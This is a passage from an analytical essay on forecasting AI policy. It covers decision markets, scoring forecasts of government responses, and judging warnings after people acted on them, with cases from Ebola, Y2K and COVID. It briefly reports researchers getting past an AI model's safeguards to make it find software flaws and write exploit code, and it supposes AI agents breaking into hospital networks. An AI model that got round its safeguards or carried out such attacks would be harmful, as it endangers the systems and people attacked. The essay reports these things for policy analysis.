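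If the time of the decision is uncertain, Hanson would open a new market before each possible decision and add the option to wait. In the version with a 45% chance for coin B, A would trade at 60 cents and B at 45. If the organiser could put off the choice until the announcement, waiting would trade at 78 cents, making it the best option.

The sequence that Hanson warns against looks normal in AI policy. For example, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in but before the FTC demanded documents. Traders in a July market on the effect of an FTC inquiry would have had to allow for what such disclosures might reveal. Letting insiders trade would help in theory, but their bets could give away official secrets.

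Traders' beliefs about one another can also create the bias, even if a government promises to follow the market's result. Suppose traders think prices will favour an emergency pause in AI training only when some of them know something alarming. They will then expect more harm if the pause goes ahead, and their bets will make it look dangerous. The government will therefore reject the pause, even if it would have helped. The organisers will then cancel the bets on the pause, so nobody will lose money on the mistaken belief.

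A commenter on Dynomight's post answers that cheap bets on an unlikely option stop being safe when they might make that option win. In the last minutes of trading, a trader who believes in the pause could also push its price far enough for it to win. Her bets would then count, and she would profit if she was right. But she would need enough money to move the price, and prices would already have to reflect everyone's private information. If they don't, the approval of the pause would still reveal something about the danger.

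Making a few decisions at random does not remove this bias if the organisers keep giving refunds. A government that adopts the pause in 80% of dangerous situations would still adopt it in 78.5% of them if it decided 5% of all cases by coin toss. Adoption would therefore remain almost as strong a sign of danger. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts remove the bias because they give no refunds and pay more for unlikely choices. If the organiser flipped the lower-priced coin 5% of the time, a contract on the original coin B would be worth 59 cents, and one on coin A 60 cents. The random choice would have to come after all the information that influences the decision.

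### A test on AI laws

A parliament that promised to randomly reject its preferred AI law one time in 20 would face public anger and probably lawsuits, and could repeal the promise as soon as the law was rejected. It also can't easily commit to a date, because a bill may change or stall for months. It could ask traders to compare "pass now" with "wait", but each delay would need another set of markets, and traders would have to split their attention and money between them.

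The Manifold newsletter points out that a trader who can earn 4% a year in a savings account has little reason to correct a price on a contract that may not pay out for years. At that rate, $1 saved today grows to about $2.56 by the end of 2050. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster by then costs 10 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 15. Buying it would turn each dollar into $1.50 on average, so she would earn more from the savings account. Organisers could pay interest on deposits, but they would also have to convince traders that the market would still exist in 2050. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson acknowledges that direct comparisons between markets and other forecasting methods cover fairly short periods, but thinks the results justify trying longer ones.

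Even patient traders have no reason to bet on the worst outcomes. Nobody can collect on human extinction, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth nothing to a selfish buyer, whatever the real danger. The price would be close to zero with or without a new law. Organisers could use a smaller disaster as a stand-in, such as $1 billion of damage from an AI-run cyberattack. But a law that prevents ordinary cyberattacks may do little about a model that escapes human control.

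Large companies could also afford to move the prices. Suppose an AI company would gain $50 million if a government dropped a planned rule. The government follows the market 80% of the time, but bets count only in the 1% of cases where a coin flip decides. Raising the price of "no rule" would then be worth about $40 million to the company on average, while its bets on that option would count only one time in 200. It could lose almost $8 billion in those cases and still break even on average. Other traders would have little reason to bet against the company because the organisers would usually cancel their bets too.

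With scaled payouts and no refunds, the company would lose on average the full amount it overpaid, so it couldn't profitably overpay by more than about $40 million. Honest traders with enough funds to bet against it could expect to win that money. In some of the studies that Teschner and colleagues review, would-be manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, but in others they succeeded and misled observers. These results aren't strong evidence about a rule that could cost one company billions.

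### Where a small trial could work

The best candidate for a decision market is a decision that an agency makes often, can safely leave to chance now and then, and can judge within weeks. Hanson reports that few organisations have been willing to try decision markets because decisions inside organisations are political, although some trials have begun in the last few years. In a light-hearted trial in 2025, Manifold users used conditional markets to choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3. Random moves would have won such a match about half the time, so the result shows little more than that people could run the system.

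A more useful market could help a public AI testing institute decide which of two teams examines each model first. Traders would bet on whether each team would find a serious security flaw within 30 days, and outside reviewers could settle the bets. The institute would pick the team with the higher price nine times in ten, so if it tested 40 models a year, about four would go to the other team. Contracts on that team would pay $10 and contracts on the favourite about $1.11. With low betting limits, a ban on traders from the companies under test and a fixed prize fund, the cost would be modest. Betting on flaws rather than deaths might also spare the institute a scandal like the one in 2003.

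The institute would need to compare the market with its usual way of choosing, for example by randomly assigning each model to one of the two methods. Forty models would be enough to show whether people trade, whether they try to steer the choice and whether staff understand the prices, but not whether the market chooses better. If the usual method found flaws in 50% of models and the market in 60%, the institute would need roughly 400 decisions under each method to detect the difference reliably.

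With that many decisions, the institute could also assign the two teams at random and count the flaws each one found. A market would be worth the extra trouble only if traders could tell which team suited which model.

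## How well can forecasters predict the official response?

Too few forecasts of AI policy have resolved to show whether forecasters can predict official responses, and many of those had ambiguous wording. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two leading AI models two days after an expert panel finished forecasting when a major government would restrict a model's release, but the order did not count as an answer to the panel's question.

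All-things-considered forecasts depend on getting the response right. Ben's 16% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack assumed that governments were 80% likely to impose security standards in time. If the real chance was 30%, he should have said 31%. In general,

error in the forecast = error in the chance of the response × effect of the response

Ben's forecast of the government response was off by 50 percentage points. The standards would have cut the risk by 30 points, so this error put his risk forecast off by 15 points (50% of 30). If the standards had been nearly useless, the same error would have barely changed his risk forecast.

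### A workshop on warning shots

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop held in spring 2023 by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and AI experts took part. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction, and asked experts what would push the world towards each. They then wrote questions about the 20 or so most important developments. For most questions, participants estimated either how likely a policy was if a warning sign appeared, or how likely a danger was if a policy was in force. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

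In one set of questions, participants forecast whether AI agents would improve their own software. They put the chance at 90% if language models could freely call themselves through their developers' interfaces, and at 67% if the US restricted such calls. They gave the restriction a 7% chance by 2027. Doubling that chance to 14% would lower the overall forecast by less than two percentage points, so even a large error in predicting the government's response would make little difference here.

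Participants also forecast whether the US would limit the computing power used to train AI models. They gave this a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" occurred before then, and 10% if not. Many reasoned that a warning shot would win support for policies that had been politically infeasible.

The organisers defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that triggers a public statement of concern from a senior official. The official could be a head of state, cabinet member, foreign minister or national security advisor from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The warning sign therefore already included a government reaction. An AI accident that killed 500 people would not count unless one of these officials publicly expressed concern, and a much smaller accident would count if one did.

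This definition could produce the whole gap between 30% and 10% even if disasters had no effect on policy. Imagine that a harmful AI incident is certain to happen, and that the US government is equally likely to be concerned about AI or indifferent to it:

| US government | Chance that it comments on the incident | Chance that it limits computing power, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 90% | 32.5% |
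| Indifferent | 10% | 7.5% |

If officials comment, the government is 90% likely to be the concerned kind, so the chance of a limit is 0.9 × 32.5% + 0.1 × 7.5%, or 30%. If they stay silent, the same calculation gives 10%. The incident itself has no effect on the chance of a limit, and the two forecasts differ only because a comment is evidence of which kind of government is in power.

As Aldred summarises it, the question also had a single deadline for the catastrophe and the policy. A limit adopted before the catastrophe would apparently count as a response to it, and a catastrophe in the last week would leave no time to respond. A better version would define the event by its harm and ask about each reaction separately:

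1. Will an AI system directly cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage within 30 days, at any time in 2027? Two named research groups outside government will judge.
2. If so, will a US cabinet member publicly express concern within 30 days of the event?
3. If so, will a binding US limit on training computation take effect within 12 months of the event?
4. If no such event occurs in 2027, will a limit take effect in 2028?

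The second and third questions both depend only on the first, so a disaster still counts even if officials say nothing about it. Rapid AI progress could cause both disasters and new laws, so the difference between the third and fourth answers still wouldn't measure only the disaster's effect.

### The forecasts that have come due

| Forecast from spring 2023 | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
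| The US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Required in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| The US limits training computation by 2025 | 30% after a moderate catastrophe, 10% otherwise | No limit |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No, though Kamala Harris mentioned it in passing |
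| Three of the largest laboratories jointly commit to constrain AI development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |

President Biden's executive order introduced the reporting requirement about five months after Aldred published the results. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. If "by 2026" means at any time before 2026, the event happened and the 15% forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.72. If the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, the score is an excellent 0.02. Aldred's summary doesn't include resolution criteria that would settle which meaning applies.

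Even on the first reading, one surprise doesn't show that the participants were bad forecasters, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Their reasoning is easier to fault, because they repeatedly returned to the idea that a warning shot would prompt action, but the reporting requirement came without any obvious AI disaster.

The laboratories' commitment is also open to interpretation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so a strict judge might say the promise does not constrain them.

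### A directive two days too late

In its May and June 2026 survey, which also produced the panel's forecasts of AI harm, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Spread evenly over the months to 2028, the 25% chance works out to 1% to 2% a month.

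Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model voluntarily, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the first restriction might come under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to give the European Commission the power to restrict or recall models from August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments wouldn't need to act if companies restrained themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

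On 2 June, while the survey was open, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars any mandatory federal licensing of model releases (*Scoop*, 2026). A forecaster who read the order could reasonably have lowered their estimate.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, the day before the survey closed. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic had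 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Nobody had reported any damage before the order, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

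The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so.

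The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count because the models were already out. Mythos had never been generally released, but Anthropic had not planned a general release that the order could have stopped. Forecasters who had predicted a later date could say that the government had regulated the use of a released model, as they expected. Those who had predicted an earlier date were closer on timing, but they had expected the first restriction to come from European law.

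A second case was even closer to the panel's question. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request, and it announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official said that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies", but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, because the government had shut down a rival's models less than two weeks before the request.

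Whether forecasters "predicted" these events depends on the wording of the question:

| Question | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a major government restrict a model's initial public release? | No | Disputed |
| Does a government legally require OpenAI or xAI to restrict access to a model? | No | No, if it was only a request |
| Does a company limit access because a government asked or ordered it to? | Yes | Yes |
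| Is the limit still in force two months later? | No | No |

The second row is close to the wording of Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a very small market that at one point gave a 40% chance of such a mandate before 2027. It covers both released and unreleased models, which avoids the panel's difficulty, but it excludes requests that a company follows voluntarily. An official interested in how much influence governments have over releases would learn most from the third question, while a lawyer would prefer the second.

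Official reactions can also enter incident counts directly. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor that Roche used for its forecasting question. The monitor's explanation for including it mentions "no realized harm". If governments restrict more models as a precaution, such entries could raise the total of incidents and hazards, and an official might take the increase as a reason for more restrictions. A question that counts only events with actual harm avoids this problem. The entry's AI-generated summary also attributes both companies' limits to government "directives", so anyone using it to settle a bet on mandatory restrictions could wrongly count OpenAI's case.

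### Other forecasts of AI law

In September 2025, Metaculus showed a 0.6% chance that, before 2026, the US would limit how much computing power a person or company may have, and a 65% chance that it would put export controls on some generative AI software. The US set no such limit, so the first forecast was right. The second is harder to judge because exports of some models were already covered by a rule from January 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, a question from another forecasting site, explains that the rule applied to the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Depending on the resolution criteria, forecasters may have had to guess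 whether a rule that was never enforced would count.

The June 2026 directive was an export control on generative AI software, and it came less than six months after the Metaculus deadline. A forecaster who had given a high probability to such a control in 2025 would have anticipated the government's method but expected it too early.

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, and the 2026 edition includes a question on whether the US will enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order" that year. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary security testing and ruled out compulsory licensing, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as an AI safety order. A reader of the blog also complained that many forecasts in the previous contest fell in a straight line to zero. The chance that a law passes by December falls as the months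 go by without one, so a forecaster can do well on many such questions by lowering the number each week, without knowing anything about politics.

Forecasters can also predict what companies will do if governments don't intervene. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 60% chance that at least one laboratory would release a leading model in 2029 without outside testing for dangerous abilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). The answer will depend on laboratories' habits as well as on law, so a "no" wouldn't prove that governments had required testing.

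Some expert studies don't use numerical probabilities. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in mid-2024. Participants rated possible AI policies from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and rated their desirability on a similar scale. They tended to think the policies they most wanted, such as a greater role for citizens, were less likely to happen, which is some evidence that they weren't just predicting what they hoped for. But nobody can calculate a Brier score for "likely", or use it to calculate an overall risk as Ben did. The participants broadly agreed that the success of European AI law would depend more on enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The later postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties supports this view, and is a reason to forecast when officials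 will start to enforce a law as well as when they will pass it.

### After a shock

Official responses to disasters in other industries vary widely. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, American regulators let the aircraft keep flying. They grounded it in March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157. Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020. After the first crash, a forecaster would have needed to predict the second to foresee the grounding and the new rules.

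Congress passed a broad oil spill law in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, having failed for more than a decade to agree on one. After hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, Congress let people freeze their credit records for free but passed no general data security law in the next five years. A question about whether Congress would "respond" to the theft could have resolved either way, depending on whether the free freezes counted as a response.

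These cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often a warning leads to a rule. Researchers would need to select events by the harm they did, such as every theft of more than ten million people's data, before looking at what lawmakers did next. That would give AI forecasters a base rate, which they could adjust for the party in power, the strength of the industry and whether a draft law was ready.

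None of the AI studies described here has tested whether people can forecast policy after a shock. The workshop's 30% figure can be tested only if a moderate catastrophe occurs, and a single case would be weak evidence. To show reliably that shocks raise the chance of a new limit from 10% to 30%, researchers would need roughly 60 periods with a shock and 60 without. They could find more cases by studying many countries or American states, but one large incident would affect all of them at once, so those cases would not be independent.

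Smaller and faster responses would be easier to test. For example, on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, tournament organisers could have asked forecasters how likely the FTC was to demand documents within 90 days, and how likely at least one state was to sue within six months. Both happened. If forecasters answered the same questions about every serious incident, organisers would soon have dozens of results to score.

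Forecasters should also ask how long a response will last. The reporting requirement in Biden's order lasted about 15 months, the Commerce Department dropped its rule for model weights after four months, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A forecaster who predicted all three measures but assumed they would stay in force would have badly overestimated how much protection remained by August 2026.

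## How can a warning be judged after people have acted on it?

The best way to judge a warning that people acted on is to check the predictions that their response didn't affect, such as those about an earlier step in the chain of events or about a place where nobody responded. The absence of harm is weak evidence, because we would expect it whether the warning worked or was wrong.

Ana, for example, warned of a 40% chance of a billion-dollar AI-run cyberattack within two years under present rules. If governments impose the security standards and no such attack happens, her forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 whether the standards prevented an attack or the danger was always tiny.

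The better a response works, the less we learn about the warning from the lack of harm. Suppose a sceptic had put the risk at 4%, and we thought Ana and the sceptic equally likely to be right. Suppose also that the standards cut the risk by three quarters, to 10% if Ana was right and 1% if the sceptic was. After two years without an attack, the chance that Ana was right falls only from 50% to 48%. If governments had done nothing, it would have fallen to 38%.

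A forecaster can therefore excuse almost any failed prediction of disaster by saying that the warning prevented it, as long as somebody took some action. Philip Tetlock heard similar excuses in his long study of expert predictions, which Collins reviews in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Some experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs because they explained most things with one big idea, said they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, but the hedgehogs still did worse than other experts. Experts also often said that their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none accepted that excuse from rivals.

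To show that a warning prevented a harm, a forecaster needs separate evidence that the harm would otherwise have happened, that the warning prompted the response, and that the response prevented the harm.

### The 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, the CDC, the US public health agency, projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. The final count for the whole epidemic was 28,610, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017).

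Those two figures are not comparable. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected 550,000 reported cases, then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. The final count includes only reported cases, so it should be compared with the 550,000, which is still about 19 times too high.

The projection was also a current-policy forecast, which assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. In another scenario, about 70% of patients were isolated or cared for safely by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. The paper called its higher projections "very unlikely" if governments carried out the measures they had just promised. The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said much the same when he released the paper, according to The Durango Herald. It would be a mistake to score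 the 1.4 million as a prediction of what would happen, because the CDC did not expect it.

But the projection was probably too high even as an estimate of what would happen without further action. Meltzer and colleagues had checked their model against about two weeks of new reports, and its estimates were within 9% for both countries. That check was too short to support a five-month projection. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August. If cases doubled every 20 days, they would reach about 400,000 by 20 January, but if they doubled every 25 days, they would reach only about 150,000. After two weeks, the two paths differ by only about 10%.

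Local data that became public in November 2014 showed that growth within districts had mostly been slower than exponential. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, Chowell and colleagues found that growth was already this slow before any large-scale intervention. They think people had begun to protect themselves, and that Ebola spread mainly within families and other close groups. Some forecasts that allowed for a strong response were also too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites one that predicted 40,000 cases in a single Liberian county at best, even with much greater control efforts. That is more than the whole epidemic's reported total, though unreported cases could explain part of the gap.

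There is better evidence that the response prevented cases. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas* found that transmission fell by 94% in nine Liberian outbreaks after community interventions began, although some of that fall might have happened anyway. For Liberia as a whole, *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) compared the 6,525 cases reported by 31 October with the roughly 23,000 that the CDC's model had projected without further action. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) estimates that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases from 23 September, just over half of the difference. But that estimate comes from the same model as the projection. The rest of the difference could reflect earlier measures, people's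 own precautions or errors in the model.

Earlier measures mattered in some places. In Lofa County, Liberia, cases were falling by the end of August, before the CDC published its projection. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of the fall to a treatment centre that had expanded from 10 beds to 100.

It is harder to establish whether the projection prompted the international response. Aid rose from about $155 million in mid-September 2014 to $2.2 billion by March 2015, and the CDC's modellers write that officials recommended a rapid increase partly because of their work. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. The CDC has an interest in that conclusion, but Chowell and colleagues also think dire early estimates were "likely the catalyst".

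The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) set out a major American response on 16 September, before the CDC published the projection, so publication can't have caused the response. However, the CDC had been using its models since early September, and Obama gave his *Remarks on the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2014) the same day as the fact sheet, just after a briefing from Frieden's team, so the projection may have influenced him before it was published. To find out whether it did, we would need to know what officials saw, when they saw it, and what they would have done on the basis of the reported cases alone.

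### Countries that did less about Y2K

Schubert gives the Y2K bug as one example of a danger that people acted to avoid. It allows a partial comparison between those who prepared and those who didn't. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, and no serious disruption followed.

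In September 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about Y2K breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found fewer problems abroad than it had expected. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person on Y2K preparation than the US. If modest preparation was enough in those countries, the American warnings look exaggerated.

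But these countries also relied less on computers and had less interconnected systems. Countries that started late could use American repair tools, and many organisations set their clocks back. The countries at greatest risk had the most reason to spend on preparation, so simply comparing countries makes preparation look less useful than it was. The outcome data are also poor. Official reports from 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many.

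Comparing firms that had repaired their systems with similar firms in the same country that had not would have removed much of this bias. Slate later reported that the committee had avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that nobody had investigated the matter since. The committee did conclude that the spending was necessary, but it had held 35 hearings urging people to prepare.

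One part of the Y2K warning can be judged without comparing countries. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, to fail. An analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairing a bank's software doesn't change whether an untouched chip fails a test. So unless the testers looked mainly at chips that had already been fixed, the forecast was wrong, and the forecasters can't say their warning prevented the failures. The tests don't show what would have happened to the bank's software without repairs.

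### Scoring the closest scenario

Forecasters who publish several scenarios can be scored on the one whose assumptions came closest to events. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections combined from several research teams. Nearly all rounds had four scenarios, made by pairing two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant.

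Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, excluded the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unexpected variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variants, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. They could not test the other scenarios, just as no one can test the branches of a conditional forecast that never occur.

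| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time before an unexpected variant made the scenarios unrealistic | 22 weeks |
| How often the combined 95% ranges contained the true number of cases | 79% |
| The same for a typical single model | 40% |
| Improvement in error score for deaths over assuming no change | 58% |
| Share of rising trends that the combined projection identified | 24% |

The combined projection was therefore useful but overconfident, and it missed most of the increases officials would especially want to know about. Two rounds in 2021 also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though their scenarios had covered Delta's actual infectiousness. Without this method, forecasters might have blamed that failure on their assumptions. The researchers still credit those rounds with an important warning of a resurgence.

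If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should also have produced the most accurate projections. They did so in only 57% of comparisons, so the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also lacked the data to check assumptions about public health restrictions, the kind of response that matters most here.

### When treatment hides the risk

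Medicine has a more routine version of the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter outcomes, uses the example of hospitals predicting which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give high-risk patients extra care after discharge, which can prevent the readmission and make the prediction look wrong.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of returning to the hospital, and follow-up visits halve that risk. About 20 return, so the model's estimate seems to have been twice the true risk. If the hospital retrains the model on these results, the model will give similar patients a 20% chance, and staff may stop the visits that lowered the risk.

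Treatment decisions can also make an inaccurate model look accurate. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction.

To separate the prediction's accuracy from the treatment's effect, the hospital has to record who received extra care. It could then compare high-risk patients who did and didn't receive it, but the comparison would be biased if staff chose the sickest patients. Choosing at random avoids that bias, and may be acceptable when there are too few nurses to visit everyone. The hospital could also run a new model for a few months without showing staff its predictions, so that they treat patients as usual and the model doesn't influence their care.

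### Judging an AI warning

These methods can be combined to judge a warning about AI. Suppose a research group predicts that AI agents will soon be able to break into a hospital's network unaided. It adds that, if protections stay as they are, attackers will use these agents to shut down 40 of a country's 1,000 hospitals in the following year. After an agent breaks in unaided during a test, AI developers block more hacking requests, and the health ministry pays for better defences. The ministry can equip only 500 hospitals in the first year, so it chooses them by lottery.

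A year later, attackers have shut down eight hospitals, two with the new defences and six without. The group says its warning prevented 32 shutdowns. But its forecast implied about 20 shutdowns among the 500 hospitals still waiting for the defences, and there were only six. Either the warning was too high, or the developers' blocks protected those hospitals too. The steps leading up to a shutdown help to show which:

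| Step | Forecast without a response | Result | Could the response have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a copy of a hospital network, with its safeguards off | By September | July | Hardly |
| Hospitals that attackers target with any AI agent | 400 | 150 | Yes, through the developers' blocks |
| Hospitals that attackers target with openly available models | 200 | 60 | Yes, but the blocks should raise it |
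| Share of targeted hospitals with old defences that attackers shut down | 10% | 8% (6 of 75) | Only slightly |

The group was right about the capability and roughly right about how vulnerable hospitals were. It seems to have overestimated how many attackers would try. Developers can't block requests to a model that people run on their own computers, and blocks elsewhere should push attackers towards such models. The blocks therefore don't easily explain the shortfall from 200 to 60, though arrests or fear of prosecution might explain some of it. Eight shutdowns are too few to measure how well the new defences worked, especially if one criminal gang caused several of them.

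Nobody could make this assessment without records that began before the response. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* notes that researchers rarely go back to check the accuracy of forecasts made during outbreaks. Disease modellers have since built shared software for storing and evaluating projections, which *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes. For the hospital warning, somebody would need to record:

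- the forecast for each step, with and without the likely responses, and the result that would show it was wrong
- the date on which each hospital and developer added protections, and what those protections were
- attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and how thoroughly anyone looked for them
- test results for the models with their safeguards off
- who received the warning and when, and what they had planned to do before they read it
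- the rule for choosing the closest scenario, which evaluators should apply before they see the number of shutdowns

Failed attacks would be the hardest to count. The Senate committee noted that companies had no incentive to report Y2K failures publicly, and a hospital that fends off an attack has little reason to report it either. The ministry could make reporting a condition of funding the new defences, but it would also need reports from the hospitals still on the waiting list.

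## How should forecasts for AI governance be written and published?

Forecasters should publish two forecasts of AI harm, one that assumes current policy continues and one that takes everything into account, including how policy might change. They should also state how likely each official response is and what it would achieve. Central banks, budget offices and climate scientists have all published figures that misled people because the policy assumption behind them was unrealistic or easy to miss.

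### What other fields assume about policy

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about interest rates, which it sets itself. *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) describes how the Bank of England used to assume that rates would stay where they were. This was simple, and it let the Bank avoid hinting at its plans. But in February 2004 the Bank forecast that if rates stayed at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target in two years and then keep rising. Anyone who believed this forecast should have expected the Bank to raise rates, which contradicted the assumption. The Bank dropped the method that August.

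The Bank of England then switched to assuming the interest rates that financial markets expect and the government's announced tax and spending plans. Ben Bernanke, in a 2024 review for the Bank, explains that this spares it from taking a public position on its own future decisions or anticipating the government's. But it has also led to forecasts that the Bank's rate-setters probably didn't believe. In February 2021, the Bank forecast high unemployment because ministers had not yet announced an extension of the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. In August 2022, it forecast a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills. In both cases, ministers acted, as most people had expected.

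Readers also had to work out from the inflation forecast whether the Bank agreed with the markets. A forecast of inflation above 2% in two or three years presumably meant that the Bank thought rates should be higher than markets expected. *Central reservations* (Taylor 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem". The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid this problem by forecasting their own interest rates. Woodford argues that no method is consistent unless the bank predicts its own conduct.

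The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, generally assumes in its baseline projections that current laws will stay the same. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, this gives lawmakers a benchmark for measuring the effects of a new bill. CBO says in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that the projections are "not intended to be a prediction".

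The difference mattered for CBO's tariff estimates in 2026. CBO (2026) projected in February that higher tariffs would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over a decade. The Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs nine days later, going by the dates in Bloomberg Government's *CBO Plans New Fiscal Estimates After Trump Cements Tariff Plan* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported CBO's estimate that the ruling would add $2 trillion to deficits. By late April, President Trump had begun to replace the lost tariffs, and CBO's director tentatively estimated that all the changes together would add $1.1 trillion (Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion*). Readers needed the $2 trillion figure to judge the effect of the ruling and the $1.1 trillion figure to judge the likely effect on the budget.

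The budget watchdog CRFB had already published a debt projection without the tariffs. *Debt Could Reach 131% of GDP Under an Alternative Scenario* assumed that courts would strike down the tariffs, that nothing would replace them and that Congress would extend various temporary measures. CBO projected debt of 120% of GDP for 2036.

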